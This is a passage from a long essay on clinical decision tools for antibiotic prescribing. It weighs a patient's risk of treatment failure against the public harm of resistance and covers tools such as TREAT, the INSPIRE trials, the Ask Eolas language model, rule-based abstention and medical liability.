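A price and a limit gave similar averages in Boominathan and colleagues' records, but they can lead to different drugs for the same patient. Suppose the limit on the chance of failure is 10%, and the price means that the second-line drug is used only if it lowers that chance by at least 8.7 percentage points. A woman with a 9% chance of failure on the first-line drug and none on the second-line drug would get the first-line drug under the limit and the second-line drug under the price. If her chances were 11% and 9%, she would get the second-line drug under the limit, although it lowers her chance of failure by only two points, and the first-line drug under the price.

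Putting a price on future resistance directs the broader drugs to the patients who gain most from them. A utilitarian would want this, and it reflects a duty to give everyone's interests their due weight. But a price sets no limit on the risk to an individual patient, so if the ecological cost of a broader drug is high enough, TREAT will recommend against it however great that risk is.

A limit expresses the doctor's duty not to expose a patient to more than a certain risk, however much other people would gain. Below the limit, the public's interest takes complete priority, no matter how much the patient would gain from the broader drug. The limit also can't justify holding drugs back by itself, because it would restrict quinolones just as much if they harmed no one.

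The limit also has to suit the illness. A 10% chance of failure means a few bad days for some women with bladder infections, but in septic shock it would add about one death per 100 patients. TREAT avoids this problem by measuring failure in years of life.

Another weakness of Boominathan and colleagues' version of the limit is that the tool falls back on a first-line drug when every drug is too likely to fail. The women at highest risk then lose the protection that the limit gives everyone else. If the limit were meant to fulfil a duty to the patient, the tool would give these women the drug most likely to work.

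TREAT could combine its ecological cost with a limit on risk, as the marginal rule can. In the acute ward, it could then have recommended treatment with less coverage than the guidelines provided for patients who could safely wait for their treatment to be corrected, but not for those in danger.

### Which values belong to the patient

Rosalind McDougall, an ethicist at the University of Melbourne, objects in *Computer knows best?* (2019) to tools that apply the same values to every patient. She discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how long patients were likely to survive. Some patients would rather have a shorter life with fewer side effects. McDougall warns that if the ranking rests on fixed, unstated values, medicine could return to the days when doctors decided what was good for patients. She wants "value-flexible" tools that start from the patient's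 own goals.

TREAT only gives advice, which the doctor and patient are free to reject, but patients can hardly object to a value they don't know about. TREAT assumes that a year of anyone's life is worth what a year of dialysis costs, and that the patient wants to maximise expected years. A violinist might accept a slightly higher risk of treatment failure to avoid a drug that can damage hearing, and TREAT should be able to take that preference into account.

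The ecological cost is different because it falls on people who have no part in the decision. Patients can decide how to weigh their own survival against their own side effects, but they have no special authority to decide that a stranger's death counts for nothing. If each patient could set the ecological cost, many would reasonably choose zero, and the tool would recommend the broadest drugs far too often.

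A flexible tool also has to keep a patient's preferences from accidentally changing how much weight it gives to other people. If the ward patient could raise the value of a year of their own life from $55,000 to $550,000, every ecological cost would count a tenth as much as before. The tool could instead let patients adjust how much they mind kidney injury or a longer illness, while keeping the value of a year of life the same for everyone.

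Howard, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*, use doctors' judgements to decide how much each feature of an antibiotic should count. They criticise earlier tools that weighed drawbacks against benefits because the importance of each factor was fixed in the software. Instead, they asked 49 British prescribers to rank imaginary antibiotics that differed in toxicity, spectrum and other features, and calculated from the answers how much each feature mattered. Toxicity counted most heavily against a drug. The tool uses these weights to score each drug, then multiplies the score by the probability that the drug will work.

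As the patient gets sicker, the tool gives more weight to injectable drugs. This part of the score is 20 times as large in the most severe cases as in the mildest, so the other features, including spectrum, matter much less. The tool therefore gives less weight to other people as severity rises, much as Leibovici, Paul and Ezra proposed.

In a simulation with 336 emergency patients, Howard and colleagues' tool covered 84% of infections, statistically no different from the doctors' 80%. It did so mostly with drugs from the WHO's Access group, the narrower antibiotics that the WHO wants doctors to use most. The tool selected an effective Access drug in 76% of cases, compared with 12% for the doctors.

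Local weights make sense for questions that prescribers understand best, such as whether a patient can manage tablets at home. Intensive care doctors in the survey preferred injectable drugs, while general practitioners preferred tablets. But the survey also helped set how much the tool favours narrower drugs, and neither patients nor the wider public took part. Doctors in Metlay's survey ranked resistance last among seven reasons for choosing a drug, so a tool that copies doctors' priorities could give resistance too little weight, which is the problem it is supposed to correct.

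## How a tool should present its advice, and what trials show

A decision tool that balances the interests of the patient and the public well still protects neither if doctors ignore it, as they eventually did with TREAT. Bolton and colleagues want such tools to give prescribers confidence. That could mean the tool's percentages are accurate, its estimates have a small margin of error, or doctors feel sure of their choice. A tool can achieve any one of these without the others.

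### Accuracy, precision and feeling sure

A tool is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the outcomes occur. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients, including the ward patient, a 6% risk of a multidrug-resistant organism. If about 60 of them have one, the tool is well calibrated for patients at that risk level. If 120 do, the ward patient's risk is probably nearer 12%, and a prompt meant only for risks below 10% should not have appeared.

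A tool can be well calibrated for a whole group and still be wrong for some of the patients in it. Suppose a tool estimates a 6% risk of a resistant organism for 1,000 patients. Of these, 900 have complete records, and 4% of them (36 patients) have a resistant organism. The other 100 were recently treated at a hospital whose records the tool cannot read, and 24% of them (24 patients) have one. The 6% estimate is right on average but far too low for the 100. Even a tool that gave every patient its own hospital's average risk could be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help a doctor decide who needs the broader drug.

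The margin of error depends mostly on how many past patients the estimate comes from. If three of 50 similar patients had a resistant organism, the estimate is 6%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 1% to 17%. If 300 of 5,000 had one, the range is about 5.3% to 6.7%. The marginal rule leads to the same drug for both estimates because it uses the expected benefit. A doctor who has promised to keep the patient's risk within a certain limit has a reason to treat the two estimates differently, since the wider range extends well past 10%. A narrow range can also be misleading, for example if all 5,000 patients fell ill ten years ago and resistance has risen since.

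A doctor's confidence is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence that the patient is getting the right drug. The trial registry ISRCTN lists a study of an AI tool whose primary hypothesis is that the tool will increase doctors' confidence in their antibiotic prescribing. A tool that made doctors more confident in bad choices would still confirm that hypothesis.

### The INSPIRE prompt

The four INSPIRE trials are the best evidence on how doctors respond to a risk estimate. For a low-risk patient, the screen shows the estimated risk and recommends ceftriaxone, a standard-spectrum drug, which the doctor can order with one click. A doctor who keeps the original order has to choose a reason, such as an allergy, a resistant organism found at another hospital, or "other". *INSPIRE Abdominal Infection Trial* (Gohil, 2024) presents this as a change of habit, from starting with a broad-spectrum drug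 and narrowing later to starting with a narrower one and broadening if necessary.

The prompt gives the absolute risk, such as 6%, and does not compare the patient with anyone else. Gohil, Septimus and colleagues explain in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* (2025) that relative risks tend to make people exaggerate a danger. "Three times the usual risk" sounds more alarming than "6% instead of 2%", although both could describe the same patient.

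Few factors raise the estimate above 10%. For abdominal infections, the main ones are earlier abdominal surgery, a previous infection with or positive test for the same resistant organism, and, for one group of resistant gut bacteria, how common they are at that hospital. The tool uses only the records of HCA Healthcare, the American hospital company that hosted the trials, so it can underestimate the risk for someone who picked up a resistant organism elsewhere. The researchers told doctors to consider anything they knew from outside those records.

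The published results include a partial check on calibration. In *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection*, the tool rated more than 94% of patients as low risk, and fewer than 6% of those later had a culture that grew a multidrug-resistant organism. In pneumonia the figure was under 2%. These averages are well below 10%, and they probably overstate the true rate of resistant infections, because a culture can pick up bacteria that aren't causing an infection. But they do not show whether patients with an estimate of 9% had a 9% risk, or whether the tool missed a smaller group at much higher risk.

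### How the researchers tested it

The researchers paired similar hospitals and randomised whole hospitals within each pair. If they had randomised patients instead, a doctor who learned from the prompts might have treated all their patients differently, which would have hidden the effect. The urinary and pneumonia trials took place in the same 59 hospitals, and the skin and abdominal trials in another group of 92, two of which dropped out.

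All the hospitals continued their routine stewardship. Those with the prompt also received monthly coaching calls, education about how the tool estimates risk, and reports on their doctors' prescribing. The trials therefore tested the prompt combined with this extra support.

The main measure was days of treatment with extended-spectrum antibiotics in a patient's first three days in hospital, with two such drugs on the same day counting as two days. For urinary infections, this fell from 392 to 326 per 1,000 patient-days in the hospitals with the prompt and rose from 431 to 446 in the others. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated the reduction at 17%.

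The table also includes the pneumonia results from *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024), and the skin and abdominal results from CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship alert tied to improved antibiotic prescribing for skin, abdominal infections* and Gohil's presentation. A hazard ratio compares how quickly something happens in two groups. A ratio above 1 means that patients in the hospitals with the prompt left hospital sooner, or moved to intensive care sooner or more often, depending on the outcome measured.

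| Infection | Patients | Fall in extended-spectrum use | Orders changed at the prompt | Leaving hospital, hazard ratio (95% interval) | Transfer to intensive care, hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary | 127,403 | 17% | 10.3% | 0.96 (0.91–1.01) | 0.98 (0.85–1.12) |
| Pneumonia | 96,451 | 28% | 12.5% | 0.96 (0.91–1.01) | 1.04 (0.89–1.21) |
| Skin | 118,562 | 28% | 9.5% | 0.99 (0.95–1.04) | 1.14 (1.00–1.31) |
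| Abdominal | 198,480 | 35% | 12.2% | 1.02 (0.98–1.06) | 1.10 (0.96–1.26) |

CIDRAP's *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds* reports that use of extended-spectrum antibiotics also fell after the third day, by 11% for urinary infections and by 22% or 23% for the other three. Doctors start most of these drugs in the first three days and often continue them, so preventing the first dose also prevents many later ones.

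### What the safety results can rule out

None of the trials found clear harm. In the urinary trial, 3.7% of patients in hospitals with the prompt went to intensive care, compared with 4.0% in hospitals without it. The results for hospital stay rule out a large average delay in discharge. For urinary infections, the lower end of the interval corresponds to a delay of a little over half a day.

These averages include many patients whose treatment the prompt did not change. The share of urinary patients who received any extended-spectrum drug fell by 3.8 percentage points in the hospitals with the prompt and rose by 1.7 points in the others. So the package kept about five or six in every 100 patients off the broader drug. If avoiding it had doubled those patients' risk of needing intensive care, the hazard ratio for all urinary patients would have risen to only about 1.06, well inside the interval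 in the table. A tripled risk would also fall inside the interval, but only just.

The results for intensive care transfers are less reassuring for skin and abdominal infections. Gohil and colleagues call the abdominal result "indeterminate", and the confidence interval for skin infections starts at 1.00. A rough pooling of all four trials gives a hazard ratio of 1.07, with a range of 0.99 to 1.14. That range is probably too narrow, because the trials shared hospitals. The pooled result is compatible with no harm or with a small increase in transfers.

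The trials also left out patients who went to intensive care within two days of admission. This makes sense for a study of people who were not critically ill, but a patient whose first drug fails badly may deteriorate within those two days. The researchers repeated the urinary and pneumonia analyses including patients who moved to intensive care after the first day, and the results barely changed.

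Extra deaths would be even harder to detect. The urinary trial's package spared roughly 1,500 patients the broader drug. At the ward patient's extra risk of about 1 in 1,000, that would mean one or two more deaths among nearly 28,000 people, before counting any lives saved by avoiding side effects. INSPIRE is therefore good evidence that this kind of restraint does not cause major harm, but it cannot show whether the ward patient gives up a small chance of survival.

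Among pneumonia patients who started on a standard drug, those in hospitals with the prompt took longer to switch to a broader one. Perhaps fewer of them needed to, since 10.8% eventually switched, compared with 11.9% in the other hospitals. But doctors who had just seen a low risk estimate might also have been slower to notice that the drug was failing.

### Why prescribing changed

Doctors who saw the prompt kept the drug they had ordered about nine times in ten. Most of the fall in extended-spectrum prescribing came earlier, when doctors chose what to order. In the urinary trial, doctors initially chose an extended-spectrum drug for 13.3% of patients in the hospitals with the prompt and 18.8% in the others. That difference is about 1,550 patients, while only 267 orders changed at the prompt. Some of the difference probably existed before the trial, because the hospitals with the prompt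 already used fewer of these drugs.

In an editorial that CIDRAP quotes, Shinya Hasegawa and Daniel Livorsi conclude that the prompts directly caused only a small part of the reduction. They suggest that doctors may have changed their habits after seeing the prompt once or twice, or after learning how the tool estimates risk, and that feedback from colleagues may have changed what doctors saw as normal. Gohil and colleagues think the prompt mattered most, because education and feedback usually take longer to work and, in this trial, both centred on the prompt.

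Both accounts could be right. A doctor who has twice seen a 3% estimate for a patient with a routine urinary infection may not order cefepime the third time. If so, part of the prompt's effect comes from what doctors learn from it, and counting only the orders it changes immediately underestimates that effect. Even so, a hospital that installed the software without the coaching should not expect the same results.

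### The judgement inside the 10% limit

The prompt mentions only the patient's own risk, so any weight the tool gives to other people is built into the 10% limit. The urinary and pneumonia papers say that an expert panel recommended the limit, but not how the panel arrived at it.

The 10% limit is far above the rough break-even risk of 0.4% for a patient like the one on the ward. The break-even figure ignores side effects and gives strangers the same weight as the patient. For harm to others alone to justify a 10% limit, the broader drug would have to cause about one death per 600 courses, 25 times the earlier estimate. The panel may have had the patient's side effects in mind, or thought resistance much more harmful than the available figures suggest. It may also have chosen a round number that doctors would accept.

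Gohil and colleagues think the limit could safely have been higher. They note that national guidance allows doctors to use trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an older drug, for urinary infections when fewer than 20% of local bacteria resist it. But that guidance covers uncomplicated infections in women. Patients in the urinary trial averaged 69 years old, nearly a third were men, and all were ill enough to be in hospital, so a drug their bacteria resist is likely to be more dangerous for them.

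Setting the same limit on the chance of a mismatch for every infection causes a similar problem, because it allows the most danger in infections where a mismatch does the most harm. Limiting the extra risk of death instead, as the IDSA panel did for sepsis, would avoid this.

The risk estimate on the screen is also easy to misread. A doctor who orders cefepime sees the risk of *Pseudomonas*, not the risk of any organism that ceftriaxone might fail to treat.

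A limit above 10% would have added few prompts, because more than 94% of urinary patients had a risk below 10%. A lower limit could matter more. With a limit of 5%, the ward patient's doctor would see no prompt, while the doctor of a patient with a 1% risk still would. The case for restraint is much stronger for the patient with a 1% risk, and the INSPIRE results do not show how much of the reduction came from such patients.

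### Doctors follow cautious advice more readily

In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), researchers at Imperial College London asked 42 doctors from 23 British hospitals whether each of 12 imaginary patients on intravenous antibiotics could switch to tablets. For some patients the doctors saw only the usual information, and for others they also saw an AI tool's recommendation, with an explanation they could open.

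The doctors took about as long either way and often made the same decisions. They could recognise and ignore incorrect advice. Where the tool made a statistically significant difference, it made them more likely to keep the patient on intravenous treatment, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for switching. If half the doctors would otherwise have switched the patient to tablets, only about 12% would do so with the tool.

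Staying on a drip is not always safer than switching early to oral antibiotics, even though it feels cautious. *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, an account from CAMO-Net, the research network behind the study, says early switching can benefit patients and remains underused. Doctors seem more willing to accept advice to continue intensive treatment than advice to hold back, which is also consistent with how rarely they changed orders in response to the INSPIRE prompt.

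This could make a balanced tool increase antibiotic use. Suppose it recommends a broader drug than the doctor's choice for ten patients and a narrower one for another ten. If doctors follow eight of the first recommendations and one of the second, seven more patients end up on broader drugs, even though the tool recommended both kinds of change equally often. INSPIRE avoided this because its prompt appeared only when it recommended a standard drug. As a result, it could not alert a doctor who had chosen too narrow a drug for a high-risk patient.

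The doctors opened the AI's explanations only 9% of the time. They said their trust in such a system would depend mainly on clinical evidence and ease of use. Explanations may still help someone who is checking a surprising recommendation, but a designer cannot rely on them to make most doctors aware of a value judgement.

CAMO-Net says the findings challenge the fear that doctors will rely too much on AI. They are somewhat reassuring, but a third of the participants specialised in infectious diseases, and the researchers recruited through personal contacts and the British Infection Association. A junior doctor on a night shift may be worse at spotting bad advice. The participants were also choosing between a drip and tablets for imaginary patients, so the experiment shows more about how doctors respond to advice than about how they would choose between a standard and a broader drug.

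### Apps and language models

Some tools help doctors find and follow their hospital's guidelines instead of estimating a patient's risk. Ask Eolas does this with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. When a doctor types a question, the software finds relevant passages in the guidelines and the model writes a short answer with links to them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

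In *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through 'Ask Eolas' (language model)*, Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues (2026) randomised 45 professionals at a London teaching hospital to use PDF documents, an ordinary guideline app or Ask Eolas in simulated cases. A prescription counted as accurate only if it took account of local resistance and its drug, route, dose and duration all matched the hospital's guidelines, so prescribing nine days instead of ten was an error.

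| Source of guidance | Accurate prescriptions | Median confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Eolas | 15 of 15 | 94 |
| Guideline app | 9 of 15 | 68 |
| PDF guidelines | 7 of 15 | 72 |

The people using PDFs felt slightly surer than those using the app, but got fewer prescriptions right. The groups were small and their confidence scores overlapped a lot, so this may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat confidence as a measure of accuracy. In Imperial College London's *Understanding antimicrobial resistance*, Waldock says Ask Eolas gives clinicians "more peace of mind", which is valuable only if the advice is right.

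The accuracy result is promising but less certain than Waldock and colleagues suggest. They report a *p*-value below 0.001 for both comparisons, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 times. Applying their test to the counts in the table gives about 0.002 against the PDFs and 0.02 against the app. With only 15 prescriptions, a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of about one in five.

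Most of the errors with the PDFs were wrong doses and durations, often because people misread complicated flowcharts. Preventing these errors helps both patients and the public, but it does not help with the ward patient's dilemma, because Ask Eolas gives whatever answer the guideline contains. If the committee gave harm to others too much weight, or none, a perfectly accurate tool would pass on that mistake to every doctor who asked.

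Waldock and colleagues also propose showing a confidence score with each recommendation. Doctors could act on recommendations that score 80 or more without further review, use their own judgement between 60 and 79, and consult an expert below 60. The scores would be useful only if they were calibrated, so that a score of 80 meant an 80% chance of being right. Even then, one in five recommendations with that score would be wrong. "Right" would also have to mean more than matching the guideline, since a doctor could take a high score to mean that the drug will probably work.

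A trial in Laos suggests that easier access to guidelines may not be enough to make prescribers follow them. *Adherence to smartphone-delivered antimicrobial prescribing guidelines in hospitals in Lao PDR* (Chansamouth, Chommanam and colleagues, 2026) compared a phone app plus training with a paper version of the same national guidelines. Six hospitals began with paper and moved to the app at different times, in random order. Among inpatients, 17.0% of prescriptions followed the guidelines with paper and 25.6% with the app.

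That apparent improvement may have had other causes, because prescribing can change over time and more of the app prescriptions came later in the study. After adjusting for this and for differences between hospitals and patients, the researchers estimated that the app raised the odds of following the guidelines by 26%, with a range from a 20% fall to a 90% rise. For outpatients, they estimated a 9% fall. The trial therefore did not show that the app helped, though a worthwhile effect in hospital is still possible.

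Shchepanik, Bai and Wise (2026), in *Antimicrobial stewardship in low- and middle-income countries*, conclude that hospitals need several sustained measures because prescribing depends on much more than access to guidance. Someone has to open an app, whereas the INSPIRE prompt appears while the doctor is placing an order. That may partly explain the different results, although the hospitals, patients and starting points were also very different.

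Language models could be most useful where specialists are scarce. AlGain, Marra and Kobayashi (2025), in *Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy?*, cite US figures showing that fewer than half of hospital stewardship programmes have a physician leader trained in infectious diseases. But EMJ's *Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Promise but Safety Gaps Remain* describes a chatbot limited to local hospital guidelines that researchers did not consider safe for routine use. Its advice was usually accurate, but it made some clinically important errors.

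Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but studies of these chatbots still measure whether the answers are correct, not whether patients recover or resistance falls. Without a guideline, a chatbot's advice would also depend on how the model weighed the patient's interests against other people's, which a doctor would find hard to tell.

### Three screens for the ward patient

The ward patient's doctor has ordered cefepime, and the tool puts the risk of a multidrug-resistant organism at 6%. The screen could show only the risk, only a recommendation, or the effects on the patient and on other people side by side. The last row uses the earlier rough estimates, converted to the same number of patients.

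| Design | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Risk only | Risk of a multidrug-resistant organism: 6% (range 5–7%) |
| Recommendation only | Standard drug recommended |
| Both effects | Per 100,000 patients like this one: the standard drug leads to about 100 more deaths among the patients, before side effects; the broader drug leads to about 7 more deaths among other people (range 1–19) |

Showing only the risk leaves the decision to the doctor, who may have information the tool lacks. But the doctor must then also decide how much weight to give the public, so two patients with the same 6% risk could get different drugs on the same ward. Judging by Metlay's survey, many doctors would give the public very little weight.

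A tool that shows only a recommendation is quick to read and treats patients consistently. But the doctor would see the same words for a patient with a 0.5% risk and one with a 9.5% risk, and could not tell which might reasonably be an exception.

INSPIRE shows the patient's risk alongside a recommendation, which is better than showing either alone. The doctor can see that the ward patient is closer to the limit than most. But INSPIRE gives no sign that the limit may serve other people as well as the patient.

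The third design shows doctors the trade-off. This could work against stewardship, because on these figures most doctors would choose the broader drug. But that drug's side effects could cancel its advantage for the patient, so a screen that left them out would mislead doctors and could make the narrower drug seem worse for the patient when it was not. Hospitals that want doctors to prescribe narrower drugs need a good estimate of those side effects more than a stronger warning about resistance.

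Showing the effect on the patient separately from the effect on others also lets doctors correct one without changing the other. If the patient mentions having a resistant infection at another hospital last month, the doctor can raise the estimate of the patient's risk and leave the estimated harm to others the same. If the tool gives only a recommendation, the doctor can only accept or reject it as a whole.

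The figure for other people is much less certain than the patient's, so it should have a range beside it to keep doctors from trusting both equally. It would also be the same for every course of cefepime, so doctors would soon stop reading it. The full comparison probably belongs in the training and feedback, which seem to have produced much of the effect in INSPIRE. The order screen could then show the patient's risk, the recommendation and one sentence saying that the hospital's limit also protects other patients. That sentence has to be on the first screen, since few doctors will open a second one.

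Some doctors might override the advice more often once they read it. Hospitals could test this by randomising wards to different versions of the screen that use the same risk estimates. The trial would need to check whether doctors override the advice for patients who turn out to need the broader drug and follow it for the rest, because a low override rate alone would not show that a version worked.

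## Whether a tool can carry a doctor's duty, and who answers for it

The doctor still has to face the patient if the drug fails, however clearly the tool explains its advice. How much of that burden a tool could take on depends on what people expect of it. It might help the doctor meet a duty to the patient, do what the duty requires without the doctor, or owe the duty itself.

A tool can help a doctor meet this duty. INSPIRE's risk estimates came from the records of more than 900,000 patients, which no doctor could consult before placing an order. But a tool can also make the duty harder to meet. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) describe the doctor as a fiduciary, someone who holds a position of trust and must act in another person's best interests. They warn that doctors who rely on an opaque system are less able to do this. A tool that hid an ecological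 cost from the doctor would have this effect.

Amugongo and colleagues want developers to publish a tool's purpose, the values built into it and the reasons for them. For an antibiotic tool, they propose workshops where patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers agree on its goals, and a dashboard for doctors that includes its failure rate. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. Ubuntu could be very useful here because it treats the community's good as part of ethics from the start. But the goal they suggest, reducing inappropriate prescriptions "without compromising outcomes", doesn't address cases where one drug would be better for the patient and another for the community. They also acknowledge that they cannot yet measure whether their principles increase trust.

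### Doing what the duty requires

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges every customer a fair price because it is good for business, not out of honesty. Software could treat the ward patient rightly in the same sense, by excluding any drug that exceeds a limit on risk and choosing the best of the rest. A patient who recovers has little reason to mind that the software felt no obligation.

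The main objection is that choosing a drug is only a small part of a doctor's duty. The doctor also has to ask about earlier infections and notice on the second day if the fever hasn't fallen. Today's antibiotic tools do little of this. More capable systems may do much more, so the objection may not hold for long.

A conscientious adviser also has to recognise when not to give advice. In *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, Gárate, Chausa and colleagues (2026) describe how an antibiotic tool could do this with fixed rules. The same inputs always produce the same output, which is either a class of antibiotic or an explicit abstention. The tool first checks that the information is complete and consistent. Clinical rules then identify the classes that might suit the patient, and a separate set of rules determines whether the tool may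 recommend any of them.

The tool abstains for one of five recorded reasons: missing information, a risk that the rules cannot assess, conflicting signals, a case that the rules exclude, or doubt that remains after the other checks. If the ward patient's notes mentioned recent treatment at another hospital but gave no test results, such a tool could abstain, whereas a statistical tool might still report 6%. But the doctor would still have to treat the patient, so abstention leaves doctors to decide the hardest cases without the tool's help.

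Gárate and colleagues make stewardship a strict requirement. The tool must prefer a narrow-spectrum class "when clinically permissible", and it rejects a broader one unless it is explicitly justified. This makes the advice easy to trace, but someone still has to make the moral judgement of whether a 6% risk of a resistant organism is permissible.

Gárate and colleagues propose testing the tool on invented cases with answers fixed in advance, and measuring how often its output matches. A tool with a dangerously high risk limit could score 100% if it applied that limit correctly. They say their framework includes no clinical validation. After a patient came to harm, such a test could help show whether the software had followed the hospital's rules, but not whether those rules were sound.

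### Owing the duty

The best argument that software could owe a duty is that companies already do. A company has no mind of its own, yet it can be made to pay damages for breaching its duty of care. A legislature could give software a similar legal status and require it to carry insurance. Amugongo and colleagues sometimes come close to treating the tool as a party to the relationship. They name both the AI system and its developers as the ones being trusted, and hope doctors will see the system as "a benevolent partner in care".

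Elsewhere they insist that a doctor's fiduciary duty "cannot be delegated to AI". They don't argue for this at length, but it seems right for antibiotic tools. A company can answer for a breach because it has money, and people who can explain what happened, apologise and change how it works. If the law held the software responsible, however intelligent it was, the patient would still need its owner or insurer to pay, and the people who chose the risk limit could blame the software.

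Amugongo and colleagues therefore argue that if a tool recommends an inappropriate antibiotic and a patient is harmed, the team responsible for the tool must acknowledge the failure, investigate it and work to repair the damage. Bolton and colleagues likewise expect that developers will need to be accountable in a similar way to clinicians, who already have to justify their decisions in a dispute. They say a tool could unexpectedly harm the public as well as the patient.

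### When the standard drug fails

Suppose the tool puts the ward patient's risk of a multidrug-resistant infection at 6% and recommends the standard drug, and the doctor agrees. The patient deteriorates and moves to intensive care, and the culture later grows a multidrug-resistant organism. This outcome doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because the 6% risk shown on the screen meant it could happen.

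The doctor has to justify applying the advice to this patient, which includes showing that they asked about infections treated elsewhere, watched the patient closely and changed the drug in time. It would be unfair to make the doctor defend the 10% limit as well, because the hospital set it. The hospital should be able to explain how it chose the limit, how much harm to patients it expected, and what it hoped to prevent. If it accepted some risk to patients for other people's benefit, it should also offer the free treatment and compensation that Rid, Littmann and Buyx propose.

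The developer has to show that the 6% estimate was sound. One patient's outcome can't show this, so someone has to check the outcomes of many patients given the same estimate. If a software update made the estimates worse, Amugongo and colleagues would want the developer to be able to restore the last stable version. They also cite the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso, who warns that opaque medical AI can leave a gap in responsibility. A hospital can close much of that gap by writing down, before anyone is harmed, who answers for the limit, the estimate and the bedside decision.

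Maliha, Thomas and colleagues (2024) explain in *How Might Antibiotic Stewardship Programs Influence Clinicians' Autonomy and Organizations' Liability?* that a claimant in a US malpractice case must show that a clinician or institution owed the patient a duty, breached it, and injured the patient as a result. Courts judge a breach by how similar practitioners would have acted in similar circumstances. The comparable test in English law comes from *Bolam* (1957), which protects a doctor whose treatment a responsible body of medical opinion would support. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion has also had to stand up to logical analysis. A doctor who gave a stable patient the standard drug under a widely accepted policy, then monitored the patient properly, would probably have a good defence under either test.

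The doctor might face more legal risk for saying nothing. Since the UK Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Montgomery*, doctors have had to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. The broader antibiotic may not count as a reasonable alternative for the ward patient, but a hospital that tells its doctors not to disclose the policy is taking a legal risk as well as a moral one.

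A patient's family who could prove a breach might still lose on causation. On the rough figures used earlier, 3% of patients like this one die when the first drug works against the infection and 4.7% die when it does not. So of every 47 patients who die after a mismatched first drug, about 30 would have died anyway, and the mismatch caused about 36% of the deaths. Courts usually ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the injury. On statistics alone, a mismatch would have to more than double the risk of death to pass that test. Evidence about the individual could change the result, for example if the patient grew steadily worse until staff switched drugs. Still, lawsuits are an unreliable way to compensate people who bear the risk of a stewardship policy. A fund that paid every such family about a third of the full amount would match the harm better, and nobody would have to prove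 which deaths the policy caused.

### When the doctor overrides the tool

Suppose the doctor rejects the advice and gives cefepime, and the patient develops a *C. difficile* infection. Maliha and colleagues think a patient harmed after a doctor ignored a stewardship recommendation might sue the doctor, while a patient harmed after the doctor followed one might sue the stewardship programme and its staff. In either case, the patient might also sue the hospital for designing the programme badly. Courts have not yet settled how to divide responsibility.

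Guidelines do not automatically set the legal standard, but a doctor who departs from them without documenting why can be liable. "Resistant infection at another hospital last month" is a strong reason to override the tool, and a doctor who recorded it would find the decision easier to defend than one who only selected "other" from the menu.

Maliha and colleagues suggest that liability may also depend on the programme's role. A programme that reviews one patient's record and gives an opinion resembles a radiologist who reads a scan without meeting the patient. A programme whose approval doctors need before they can prescribe a drug is more like an intensive care specialist allocating limited beds. Other programmes mainly teach, or collect and adapt guidelines. The INSPIRE prompt is closest to the radiologist, because it assesses one patient and leaves the decision to the doctor.

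The less room a hospital leaves doctors to disagree, the more the liability could fall on the specialist or programme that makes the decision. This seems fair, since a hospital that blocked cefepime should answer for patients who needed it. But adding an override button should not free a hospital from responsibility for a bad limit, because a doctor on a busy night shift may have no time to find out what is wrong with the advice.

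Most overrides never lead to a complaint, because the patient recovers. If a hospital investigates only after someone is harmed, a doctor who gives cefepime to nearly everyone will seldom have to explain why. Reviewing a random sample of decisions, including those that followed the tool, would catch this habit and show where the tool gives poor advice.

### Strangers rarely have a claim

Maliha and colleagues consider claims from people harmed by poor stewardship. The most likely claim comes from a patient who develops *C. difficile* after taking an inappropriate antibiotic. But the bacterium also spreads between patients, and it is more common in hospital units that use more antibiotics. A patient who never took an antibiotic could therefore argue, perhaps in a class action, that the hospital's weak stewardship caused their infection.

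A stranger who caught a resistant infection in another town next year would have a much weaker case against the ward doctor. The doctor never took that person on as a patient, and either drug might count as accepted practice. The stranger would also have to show that this prescription caused the infection, rather than one of countless others. Negligence law works best when one person injures another, so it is poorly suited to harm that many prescriptions cause together.

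The law in effect gives harm to others a weight of 0 in this decision. Patients can sue over side effects as well as undertreatment, so a doctor who thought only about lawsuits would have reasons to avoid both undertreatment and an unnecessary broad drug. Still, the interviews on defensive prescribing suggest that doctors fear undertreatment more. The interviews can't show how many extra prescriptions this fear causes, but the law does little to counteract it, because the strangers harmed by overuse almost never sue.

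Judging doctors by accepted practice also tends to protect existing habits. If most doctors prescribe broad-spectrum antibiotics for urinary infections, a doctor who does the same is acting as similar practitioners would. The standard can change when hospitals change their practice together. Maliha and colleagues report that US federal rules now effectively require stewardship programmes in most inpatient and long-term care settings, and these programmes can help shape what counts as normal care locally.

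Hospitals could also reduce the fear directly. The doctor in Cutrell and Sanders' meropenem case may have given way to the stewardship physician because someone senior now shared the responsibility. A prompt can't share it, but a hospital could promise in writing to support any doctor who follows the prompt and monitors the patient properly.

### Device rules and prescribing without a clinician

Medical-device rules allow regulators to examine a tool before it harms anyone. The EU's 2017 device regulation covers software that informs treatment decisions and generally requires an independent body to assess it. Software whose errors could cause death or irreversible harm falls into the strictest class. The regulation requires weighing a device's risks against its benefits to the patient, so a developer could struggle to justify a risk to the patient by pointing to benefits for other people.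 Great Britain's 2002 regulations also treat software with a medical purpose as a device.

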